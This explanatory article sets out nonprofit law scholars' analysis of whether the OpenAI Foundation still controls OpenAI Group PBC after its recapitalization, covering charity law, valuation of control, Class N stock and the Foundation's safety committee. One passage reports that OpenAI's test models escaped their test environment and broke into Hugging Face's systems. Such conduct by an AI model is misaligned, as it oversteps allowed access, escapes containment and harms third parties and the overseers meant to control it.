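# Nonprofit law scholars on whether the OpenAI Foundation keeps meaningful control of OpenAI

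## What did OpenAI's nonprofit control, and what does charity law ask of its board?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity, a Delaware nonprofit corporation named OpenAI, Inc., set up a for-profit business to raise money from investors and kept legal control of it. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a company with ordinary shares, and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI calls this its recapitalization. The Foundation can still appoint the company's directors, and scholars of nonprofit law disagree about how much control this gives it.

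Three of those scholars have written about OpenAI since early 2024. Rose Chan Loui is the first executive director of the UCLA law school's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Jill Horwitz, a UCLA professor of law and medicine, was the center's founding faculty director. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at LMU Loyola Law School, is its senior scholar in residence.

### What the law asks of a charity

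A charity, unlike an ordinary business, can't change what it does whenever its directors think something else would pay better. Chan Loui, in a 2025 article for the online publication ProMarket, calls a charity's purpose a binding commitment to the public. The purpose that counts is the one in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation under state law. OpenAI's founders filed theirs on December 8, 2015, and a copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) at California's charity registry. The certificate rules out private gain and makes the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes it lists.

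Directors of any corporation owe it fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves and pay attention, and they must put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In a business, the stockholders ultimately benefit, but a charity has no stockholders, so its directors owe these duties to the organization and its purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees cite the case in their open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025).

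The state attorney general enforces such a duty. No outsider could do so by voting out OpenAI's directors, because its early bylaws, in the same 2017 filing, made the directors the nonprofit's only members and gave members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. The board therefore picked its own successors. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds its assets there.

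In California, a public benefit corporation is a charity, and the state's registration form uses "charitable" and "public benefit" as synonyms. A Delaware public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders. Under the Delaware statute, as summarized in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. The statute doesn't require them to put the public benefit first. According to Not for Private Gain, stockholders can sue if they think the directors have neglected profit, but the intended beneficiaries can't sue. When co-host Bethany McLean asked what a merely aspirational goal of this kind means, Chan Loui answered, "It's good PR," in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an episode of the podcast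 Capitalisn't.

### A charity in charge of a business

The 2015 certificate gave the nonprofit the fairly modest job of funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" for the benefit of the public, and seeking to open-source the results "when applicable". Donors gave $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that by 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power that advanced AI required. They wrote that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

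In 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs it, and limited partners, who invest and share the profits but don't manage. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), the nonprofit owned and controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP. OpenAI GP LLC also managed the partnership's subsidiary, in which Microsoft had invested. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled all three entities.

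The investors agreed to this in writing. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to the state's attorney general, calls that cap preposterously high. Still, the first page of *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the agreement for an OpenAI investment vehicle, warns that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that there may never be one.

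The nonprofit itself stayed very small. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) lists 11 employees and about $21 million in assets. It also lists GPT-3 as one of the charity's research accomplishments, achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." The nonprofit relied on that control to pursue its purpose, so the later plan to give up that control alarmed charity lawyers more than a sale of other property would have.

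The nonprofit changed its purpose on April 23, 2020, by amending its certificate. The new purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The amendment dropped the promise to seek open-source release. Chan Loui said on Capitalisn't that a person she had asked about the rewrite told her it was deliberate, because the organization had taken some risks and wanted to bind its future conduct.

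The scholars quote both versions, which are easy to confuse. Their March 2024 essay gives the 2015 wording, four years after the amendment, while Chan Loui and Horwitz used the 2020 wording in February 2025. In a court filing against its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) asserts that its "one mission" since December 2015 has been AGI that benefits all humanity. That may well describe what the founders wanted, but the certificate they filed doesn't mention AGI.

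### The firing of November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and directors who had opposed him left the board.

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz responded with "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries", published in *Tax Notes Federal* in February 2024 and summarized in the essay of the following month. They thought the 2019 structure was carefully designed. It put the charity in command and bound the investors to the charity's purpose. But they wrote that even the best-designed structure is worth nothing unless the directors do their duty. Most of the directors who voted to fire Altman, the chief executive, had no financial interest in the business. They seemed worried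 that they could no longer supervise him or tell whether he was advancing the charity's purpose. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that if that was the directors' reason, they were acting responsibly.

The scholars' reading is conditional because the board gave little explanation at the time. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* collects allegations that came out later, including that Altman misled the directors about safety processes and withheld financial information. These would fit the scholars' reading, but they are still allegations, and OpenAI did not publish the results of the investigation it commissioned from a law firm.

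Altman's return is better evidence, because it shows the limits of the board's formal power. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him as chief executive, and the dismissal took effect, but they had no way to keep the staff from leaving afterward. In 2019 OpenAI had moved most of its employees into the for-profit arm and given them a financial stake in it, and by late 2023 that business was worth $80 billion to $90 billion. The scholars remarked that the employees' protest letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain financially. OpenAI rejects this, and its lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for treating the protest as a cash grab. The employees' motives may matter less than both sides suppose, because the board would have faced a mass departure even if every employee had acted out of devotion to the mission.

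Altman's reinstatement can also be defended as a proper use of the directors' judgment. A charity that pursues its purpose through a leading AI laboratory gains little if that laboratory is abandoned, unless the laboratory has become a threat to the purpose. Chan Loui recalled that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, had said that shutting OpenAI down could be the right thing to do, given its purpose. In OpenAI's view, the episode led to better governance. Its letter lists five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) drew the opposite conclusion within two months and urged California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution.

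### The plan to give up control

The scholars' March 2024 essay warned that a reconstituted board might dissolve the charity or rewrite its purposes, either of which would require notice to regulators. On December 27, 2024, in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) instead proposed to keep the nonprofit but end its control of the for-profit arm, which would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the whole business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

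Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure, and their funding terms gave them leverage. An October 2024 funding round would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The next round, in April 2025, brought $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and OpenAI risked having to return $20 billion of it if it did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, according to Chan Loui.

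Chan Loui and Horwitz (2025), in the Bloomberg Law article *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, argued that the plan amounted to abandoning the charity's purpose and that the law would probably not permit it. Under the cy pres doctrine, a charity that wants to redirect its assets to a new purpose typically has to go to court, with the attorney general taking part. The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It considers the proposed replacement only if one of those grounds applies, and the replacement must come "as near as possible" to the original purpose.

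Three of the grounds are easy to rule out. Making sure that AGI benefits humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose counts as wasteful when the charity has more assets than the purpose can use, and OpenAI was complaining that it had too little capital. The remaining ground, impracticability, is poorly defined, and courts rarely apply it. OpenAI would have argued that its purpose was impracticable because investors dislike nonprofit constraints. Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that a court would accept this, because the nonprofit's purpose is to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI.

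Chan Loui and Horwitz's argument is most open to attack on this point. McLean argued on the podcast that if other companies build AGI anyway, a nonprofit that controls a declining laboratory ensures nothing. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, partly supports her, since it states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective. But the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build beneficial AGI, and it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI could therefore lose the race and still fulfill its mission under the Charter, so the text supports Chan Loui and Horwitz more than McLean.

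They thought the plan would fail the second test as well. Grants for health care, education and science can do a lot of good, but they have little to do with how anyone develops AGI. The 2020 amendment strengthens the scholars' argument. Under the 2015 clause, a foundation that paid for AI research would have stayed close to its original job. The 2020 clause names an outcome, and a nonprofit that only makes grants has much less influence on that outcome than one that controls the laboratory. Chan Loui reports OpenAI's position that the plan changed the nonprofit's activities but not its purpose. She finds this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI.

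Chan Loui and Horwitz did not insist on control at any price. They named three conditions under which the nonprofit could give it up and still serve something like its old purpose:

- It would have to receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for the loss of control, and enough ready money to operate.
- More than half of its directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
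- Its new work would have to include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, the new OpenAI among them.

*Not for Private Gain* takes the stricter view that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because the money could not buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had. It compares the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

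### The reversal and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI dropped the plan on May 5, 2025, before it had to ask a court for permission to change its purpose. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told employees that the decision came after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by those attorneys general. By both accounts, the pressure to keep control came at least partly from outside OpenAI. Its board, which had the legal duty to protect the purpose, had spent months preparing to hand over control.

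Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition in their letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They wrote that there was no "conversion" and no change of control. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. The lawyers also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets, saying that in 2019 the nonprofit had exchanged some of its property for a stake in the business at a value set by an independent appraiser. They pointed to Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also argued that OpenAI needed capital to pursue its mission. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and the lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind,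 AGI would belong to companies with no charitable purpose.

This is a strong answer to the December plan. A nonprofit that keeps both its purpose and its control has no need of cy pres, so most of Chan Loui and Horwitz's February argument no longer applied. But the letter also describes a change that led to the next dispute. It presents profit under the old structure as "always subordinated to the social mission", while under the new one the PBC's directors balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. Not for Private Gain took up this difference in a follow-up letter that May. Its signers warned that directors of a Delaware PBC would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the company's certificate, as it had done in the operating agreement of the business that the PBC was to replace.

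## What was control worth, and was the nonprofit paid for it?

A nonprofit can keep control of a company and still give up valuable property. Under the plan of May 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit would exchange its claim on the company's largest profits for ordinary shares. Charity law allows such an exchange only at a fair price, so someone had to work out what the nonprofit owned and what it was worth.

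### Why control has a price of its own

If a charity's directors sell a building for half its value, wealth meant for the public goes to a private buyer. Directors therefore have to get fair market value, which is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both knew the relevant facts and neither had to make the deal.

The usual way to find that price is to bargain at arm's length, with each side looking after its own interests. This was difficult at OpenAI because Altman ran the business and sat on the nonprofit's board, and whatever the nonprofit failed to get would stay with the employees and investors. Chan Loui said in late 2024 that the nonprofit should have its own lawyers and valuation experts.

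Control counts as a separate asset because buyers usually pay extra for it. Someone who buys 5% of a company gets 5% of the profits and very little say, while someone who buys enough shares to choose the directors can replace the managers or change the strategy. The extra amount paid per share for that power, called the control premium, is often 20% to 40% of the share price. In late 2024, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, Chan Loui's understanding was that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed a premium was due.

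Control also had a value to this nonprofit that no bid would reflect. In a podcast interview recorded on May 6, 2025 (80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*), Chan Loui called control from inside the company "a really significant asset" for the nonprofit's purpose.

### What the nonprofit held

Before October 2025, the nonprofit had the power to direct the business, a right to the profits above the investors' caps, and a claim on AGI itself. It also had an ordinary stake, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2%.

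The nonprofit's power to direct the business went further than a shareholder's vote. It controlled the general partner, so it could give the business instructions as well as replace its chief executive. The nonprofit couldn't simply auction this power to find its price, because a charity bound to a purpose can't sell to just anyone. It is also unclear which value of the company to use, since investors will pay more for it without the nonprofit's constraints. A seller would ask for a share of that higher value, because that is what the buyers end up owning.

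The profits above the caps are even harder to price, because the nonprofit would be paid last. Chan Loui calculated in late 2024 that if Microsoft had invested $10 billion and could earn 100 times that amount, it alone could collect $1 trillion before the nonprofit received its share. The nonprofit's claim would therefore pay nothing in most futures but an enormous amount in a few. If there was a 1% chance that profits above the caps would one day reach $10 trillion, the claim would be worth about $100 billion, before any discount for the wait. At a 0.2% chance, it would be worth $20 billion, and no data could show which estimate is right.

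Investors' push to remove the profit caps is decent evidence that the nonprofit's claim to profits above those caps was worth something. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that if the caps meant nothing, she didn't think people would "fight so hard" to remove them. Altman explained the change by saying that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a crowded market. The push is weaker evidence that the claim was worth a lot, since investors also had a simpler reason to want ordinary shares, which are easier to understand and sell.

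The nonprofit's claim on AGI was unusual among these assets because its value depended on a term with no agreed definition. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft had an incentive to say AGI had not arrived, while the nonprofit would gain by saying it had.

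The nonprofit lost most of this claim in the recapitalization. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Foundation has no right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors, and Microsoft's rights no longer stop at AGI.

### From $30 billion to $167 billion

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, estimated in 2024 that the nonprofit's interest was worth at least $30 billion, about a fifth of the $157 billion at which investors valued OpenAI that October. Weissman relied on the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993. Blue Cross at first offered the public little in return, but after regulators pressed for full value, the conversion endowed two health foundations with more than $3 billion in 1996.

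Blue Cross shows that a state can insist on payment, but it is little help in setting the amount. An insurer can be valued on its premiums, members and past earnings, whereas OpenAI's value lay mostly in profits it had yet to make. Horwitz, who has studied these health care conversions, has cautioned that some of the foundations they created should have received a lot more.

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported a proposal to give the nonprofit a stake worth about $30 billion. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $340 billion. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

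On February 10, 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Chan Loui thought the bid would make it hard for the board to accept a much lower price from OpenAI's own investors. The board rejected the bid within days. Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion, so the figure isn't a reliable market price. But the offer was for the nonprofit's whole position, including control, and it equaled 62% of OpenAI's October valuation, or 29% of the valuation OpenAI was then seeking.

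The nonprofit's proposed stake grew after that. Board chair Bret Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* on September 11, 2025, that it would exceed $100 billion. When the recapitalization closed on October 28, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

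The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. OpenAI describes the terms only in outline. The warrant runs for 15 years and pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The higher the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

A newer figure comes from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The New York Times reported on December 1, 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), that the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares, presumably the warrant. Very little of it was money the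 Foundation could spend. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand, and it gave away about $41 million in grants, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. (The recapitalization had closed only two months before the year ended.)

### What the Foundation would be owed: an illustration

OpenAI's figures value the nonprofit's 26% stake at $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. If we assume, only for illustration, that $130 billion was a fair price for the nonprofit's rights to profit and that full control is worth a 20% premium, then the total the nonprofit was owed depends on what happened to control.

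| What happens to control | Premium on the 26% stake | Premium on the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit sells it | $156 billion | $230 billion |
| The nonprofit keeps half of it | $143 billion | $180 billion |
| The nonprofit keeps all of it | $130 billion | $130 billion |

The middle column uses the usual definition of the premium, an extra amount on the shares that carry control, so it takes 20% of $130 billion, or $26 billion. The right-hand column takes 20% of the full $500 billion. A negotiator for the nonprofit could argue for this larger base because the nonprofit had power over the whole company regardless of how many shares it owned. "Half" is also a convenience, since there is no agreed way to measure a fraction of control.

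If the Foundation kept all of its control, it sold none and OpenAI owed it no premium. If it kept only part, then on these assumptions the same $130 billion was between $13 billion and $50 billion too low. Whether the price was fair therefore depends on how much control the Foundation still has. OpenAI says the Foundation continues to control the company. Not For Private Gain calls the new arrangement a "significant downgrade" from the direct management power the Foundation had before. If that is right, the Foundation was owed something for the control it gave up.

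### Was giving up the uncapped profits a good trade?

In May 2025, Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that losing the profits above the caps was "not a bad deal" for the nonprofit, provided that it got enough in return. She mainly meant control over the charitable purpose, including the ability to slow development down and to put profit second. She also wanted the nonprofit to keep a significant share of future profits, which she thought it was due because it had started the enterprise with its donors' money, its intellectual property and its first employees.

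A rough estimate can assume that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that the 2% stake was the nonprofit's share of everything below that. The old rights would then have paid the nonprofit less than a 26% stake until the owners' total returns reached about $1.3 trillion. Above that level, the old rights would have paid more, and the gap would have widened quickly. At $5 trillion, they would have paid about $4 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion for the 26% stake. The warrant would only start to pay at $5 trillion, assuming no new shares were issued. If the caps were higher, the crossover would rise in proportion, to about 1.3 times their total.

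So the Foundation gave up a very large payment in a few extreme futures in exchange for a solid payment in many ordinary ones. Most charities would probably take that deal, but this charity's purpose is about AGI, and the extreme futures are the ones in which AGI makes a few owners extremely rich. OpenAI used to present the caps as its way of making sure such profits benefited humanity. Chan Loui's condition therefore matters a great deal. She would accept less money in those futures if the nonprofit had more say over how they came about.

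The warrant gives the Foundation back some of the upside, but Not For Private Gain worries that it also gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. Its statement describes the trigger as a tenfold rise *within* 15 years. By OpenAI's description, only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra, which somewhat weakens the worry. The Foundation still profits from a high share price, but it would do so through its 26% stake even without a warrant.

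Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the harshest verdict on the price in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, along with valuable control rights. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. His estimate could be right if extremely high profits are likely enough, but it could be far too high if the profit caps were so generous that profits would rarely have reached them.

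Not For Private Gain says its signers would be pleased with the outcome if the nonprofit's stake and warrant together came close to the expected value of what it gave up, using the projections OpenAI shows its investors. They think this is unlikely, but they can't calculate it because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps.

The attorneys general could demand documents that outside critics never saw. The Delaware Department of Justice hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company, an independent financial adviser, to analyze the transaction. One of the department's stated aims was to make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly in financial terms, and the department did not object to the final deal. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers also counseled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

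Delaware's adviser was not working for OpenAI, and the nonprofit's stake ended up at more than four times the figure reported in January, although much of that increase came from the rise in the company's value. Both facts count in the deal's favor. But Delaware's announcement does not value what the nonprofit gave up, and deciding not to object is weaker than finding that the nonprofit got full value. Neither Moelis's analysis nor the advice the nonprofit's board received is public. OpenAI's account of the warrant omits the set price and the number of shares, so outsiders can't check the $26.8 billion figure either.

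## Does the power to appoint the company's board amount to control?

OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, but gave few details of how. The next day, Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that she wanted the nonprofit to have the final word on how the company develops AI, regardless of how much stock it owned. She wanted its directors to get full and candid information and to have their own experts. She also thought OpenAI's definition of an independent director was too narrow, because it covered only ownership of OpenAI. Charities normally ask about interests in business partners too.

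Horwitz was more skeptical. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), she said that "if all they're doing is appointing people and deciding whether to go public," she didn't see how the charity's purpose would continue to control the company. Aprill, as in 2024, mainly emphasized the directors' role, saying "it comes down to the board doing its duty". These analyses predate the final terms, which OpenAI agreed on with California's attorney general on October 27, 2025.

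### How the final terms compare

On paper, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) grants most of what Chan Loui asked for.

| Chan Loui's request, May 2025 | Final terms, October 2025 | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over safety, whatever the shareholding | A Foundation committee can halt a release, and company directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | The public terms don't define "safety and security" |
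| Full information | The committee's chair can attend every company board meeting and receives what the directors regularly receive | Management still decides what to tell the board |
| Experts and staff of its own | The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models, free of charge | The Foundation has no publicly known oversight staff |
| A stricter test of independence | Most company directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgment | The company's board decides who passes |

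The right to information does not ensure that executives are candid with the board. In 2023 the directors complained that Altman was not, and a seat at board meetings would not have solved that problem.

The right to staff and research is stronger. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. But the Foundation has to use this right. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but found no public evidence of anyone hired to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the Foundation's committee can stop the company from releasing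 a model.

The new independence test is broader than the one Chan Loui criticized because it covers relationships as well as shares, but it is weakened by having the company's directors apply it to one another. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers, large enough that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

### Why 26% of the equity isn't 26% of the votes

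A company can issue several classes of stock with different rights. Founders often use this to sell most of a company while keeping most of the votes. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's ordinary equity, which gives it a claim on the company's value. Its power over the board comes from separate shares called Class N stock. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), by the Harvard corporate law scholars Fried and Reiter, the company's certificate of incorporation gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it holds even one Class N share.

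The Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose every director. It could also keep the stake and give up the Class N stock, which would leave it a large minority shareholder with no special power. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board makes that choice.

While the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to:

- sell itself or its material assets
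- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- change its corporate governance guidelines
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

Going public isn't on this list, but it may well involve changes that are. Companies often rewrite their share classes when they go public, so the Class N stock will matter more once OpenAI does. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, wrote that OpenAI had filed its first paperwork to go public and would be the first charity to take a company it controls public. Their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to pause the listing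 or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks of this structure. They expect many investors to be surprised that a charity picks the directors and must put its mission above the share price.

The charity's supporters have the opposite worry, that the listing could weaken the Foundation's rights. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's rights would remain in force after the listing.

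### Who can remove whom

Not For Private Gain calls the Foundation's power to remove directors "non-exclusive", while Fried and Reiter write that investors cannot dismiss the people who guard the mission. Both are right, because the first claim is about the company's board and the second is about the Foundation's. The company's certificate lets a two-thirds vote of the other shareholders remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. No shareholder can remove the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors.

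The two sources differ on how the vote works. Not For Private Gain assumed that the Foundation's 26% would help it protect a director whom investors wanted to remove. Fried and Reiter read the clause as counting only the shares the Foundation doesn't hold. In that case, investors would need two-thirds of the remaining 74%, or about 49% of all shares, to remove a director. Microsoft's 27% is more than a third of that 74%, so if every share carries one vote, the other investors couldn't remove a director without Microsoft's agreement.

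Fried and Reiter think investors' power to remove directors matters little, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with anyone it likes. Not For Private Gain worries that investors could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The Foundation's right to name the replacement makes an investor takeover of the board very unlikely, but directors who want to keep their seats might still avoid annoying large investors.

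The chief executive, Sam Altman, is now harder to fire. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, analyzed the bylaws the company adopted in October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), he found that firing Altman now takes two-thirds of the company's directors who aren't employees, whereas before it took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. If the company now has eight such directors (the original six plus Vélez and Vince), firing him takes six votes, so three directors can block it.

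Schizer testified for the side suing OpenAI, and the rule is less of a barrier than it looks because the Foundation's board could replace company directors who protected Altman, and the new directors could then dismiss him. That would be slower and much more public than the November 2023 vote, and it would require the Foundation's directors to act against people they sit with on the company's board.

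### An unsafe model and an advertising plan

The Foundation's directors serve only the mission, while the company's directors must balance it against other interests under Delaware's public benefit corporation statute. On safety and security, however, the company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission and protects them from liability for doing so. The extent of the Foundation's control therefore depends on the kind of decision.

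The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards for a new model it thinks is dangerous, or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allow the release. The memorandum requires a contract between the company and the Foundation to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On this subject, the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests, so they can't object that a delay would cost billions. The Foundation could remove directors who ignored the committee.

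The committee has used this authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the veto is more than a formality. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed which models the committee delayed, why, and for how long, since a company has little reason to resist a short delay.

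The committee is less able to act on a decision that nobody brings to it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee has authority over how models are developed as well as whether they are released, so this was probably within its remit. Not For Private Gain, however, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

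The committee's authority may be very wide. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise some safety issue, which could give the committee a veto over much of what the company does. The memorandum also applies the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" that members take as part of the committee, so the committee can arguably bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. The details are in a board resolution of September 15, 2024, and in the contract, neither of which is public.

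Suppose the company wants to fill ChatGPT with advertising. It doesn't need the Foundation's approval for that, and the committee has no say unless the advertising raises a safety issue. The company's directors balance the mission against profit, and a court would uphold almost any balance they struck, as long as they were informed, had no personal stake, and didn't make a decision that no sensible person would approve. If the Foundation objected, it could persuade the directors or replace them, whereas under the old structure it could have told the company not to run the ads.

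Whether that loss matters depends on which scholar's test applies. Chan Loui agreed on 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit doesn't need to care about "every little product", as long as it can stop or slow the next major development. The final terms come close to giving it that power. The show's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that owners rarely overrule a company on particular business decisions, so the nonprofit may have lost a power it would hardly ever have used.

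Horwitz's question is harder to answer, because a mission to make AGI benefit everyone covers more than preventing accidents. It presumably also covers who can afford the technology, what the company does with its users' trust, and which laws it lobbies for. Not For Private Gain cites lobbying as an example of a decision where the company's commercial interests could conflict with the mission and the mission-only rule doesn't clearly apply. On these subjects, the Foundation does little more than appoint people, which is what worried Horwitz.

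Not For Private Gain compares the old structure, the December 2024 plan and the final terms, and finds the same division. The mission came before profit in every decision under the old structure, would have come first in none under the December plan, and now comes first in decisions about safety and security. The company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, with its promise not to race a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. That promise doesn't legally bind the company because OpenAI did not write it into the certificate.

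### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's board holds all of these powers, and seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board when the recapitalization closed. Kolter was the exception, because the memorandum bars the committee's chair from being a company director.

The attorneys general asked for a little more separation between the two boards within a year. California required at least one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two Foundation-only directors, including Kolter. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, although one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

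The second Foundation-only director appears to be Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced on September 9, 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He was unusually critical for an incoming director, writing that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

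If Christiano stays off the company's board, his appointment meets Delaware's requirement. It also meets California's, unless "current" meant someone already serving in October 2025. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, would then sit only on its board. That total includes the eight directors OpenAI listed after the recapitalization, plus Vélez, Vince and Christiano, and assumes none has left. Removing a company director would take a majority of six, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four votes from people who also sit on the company's board.

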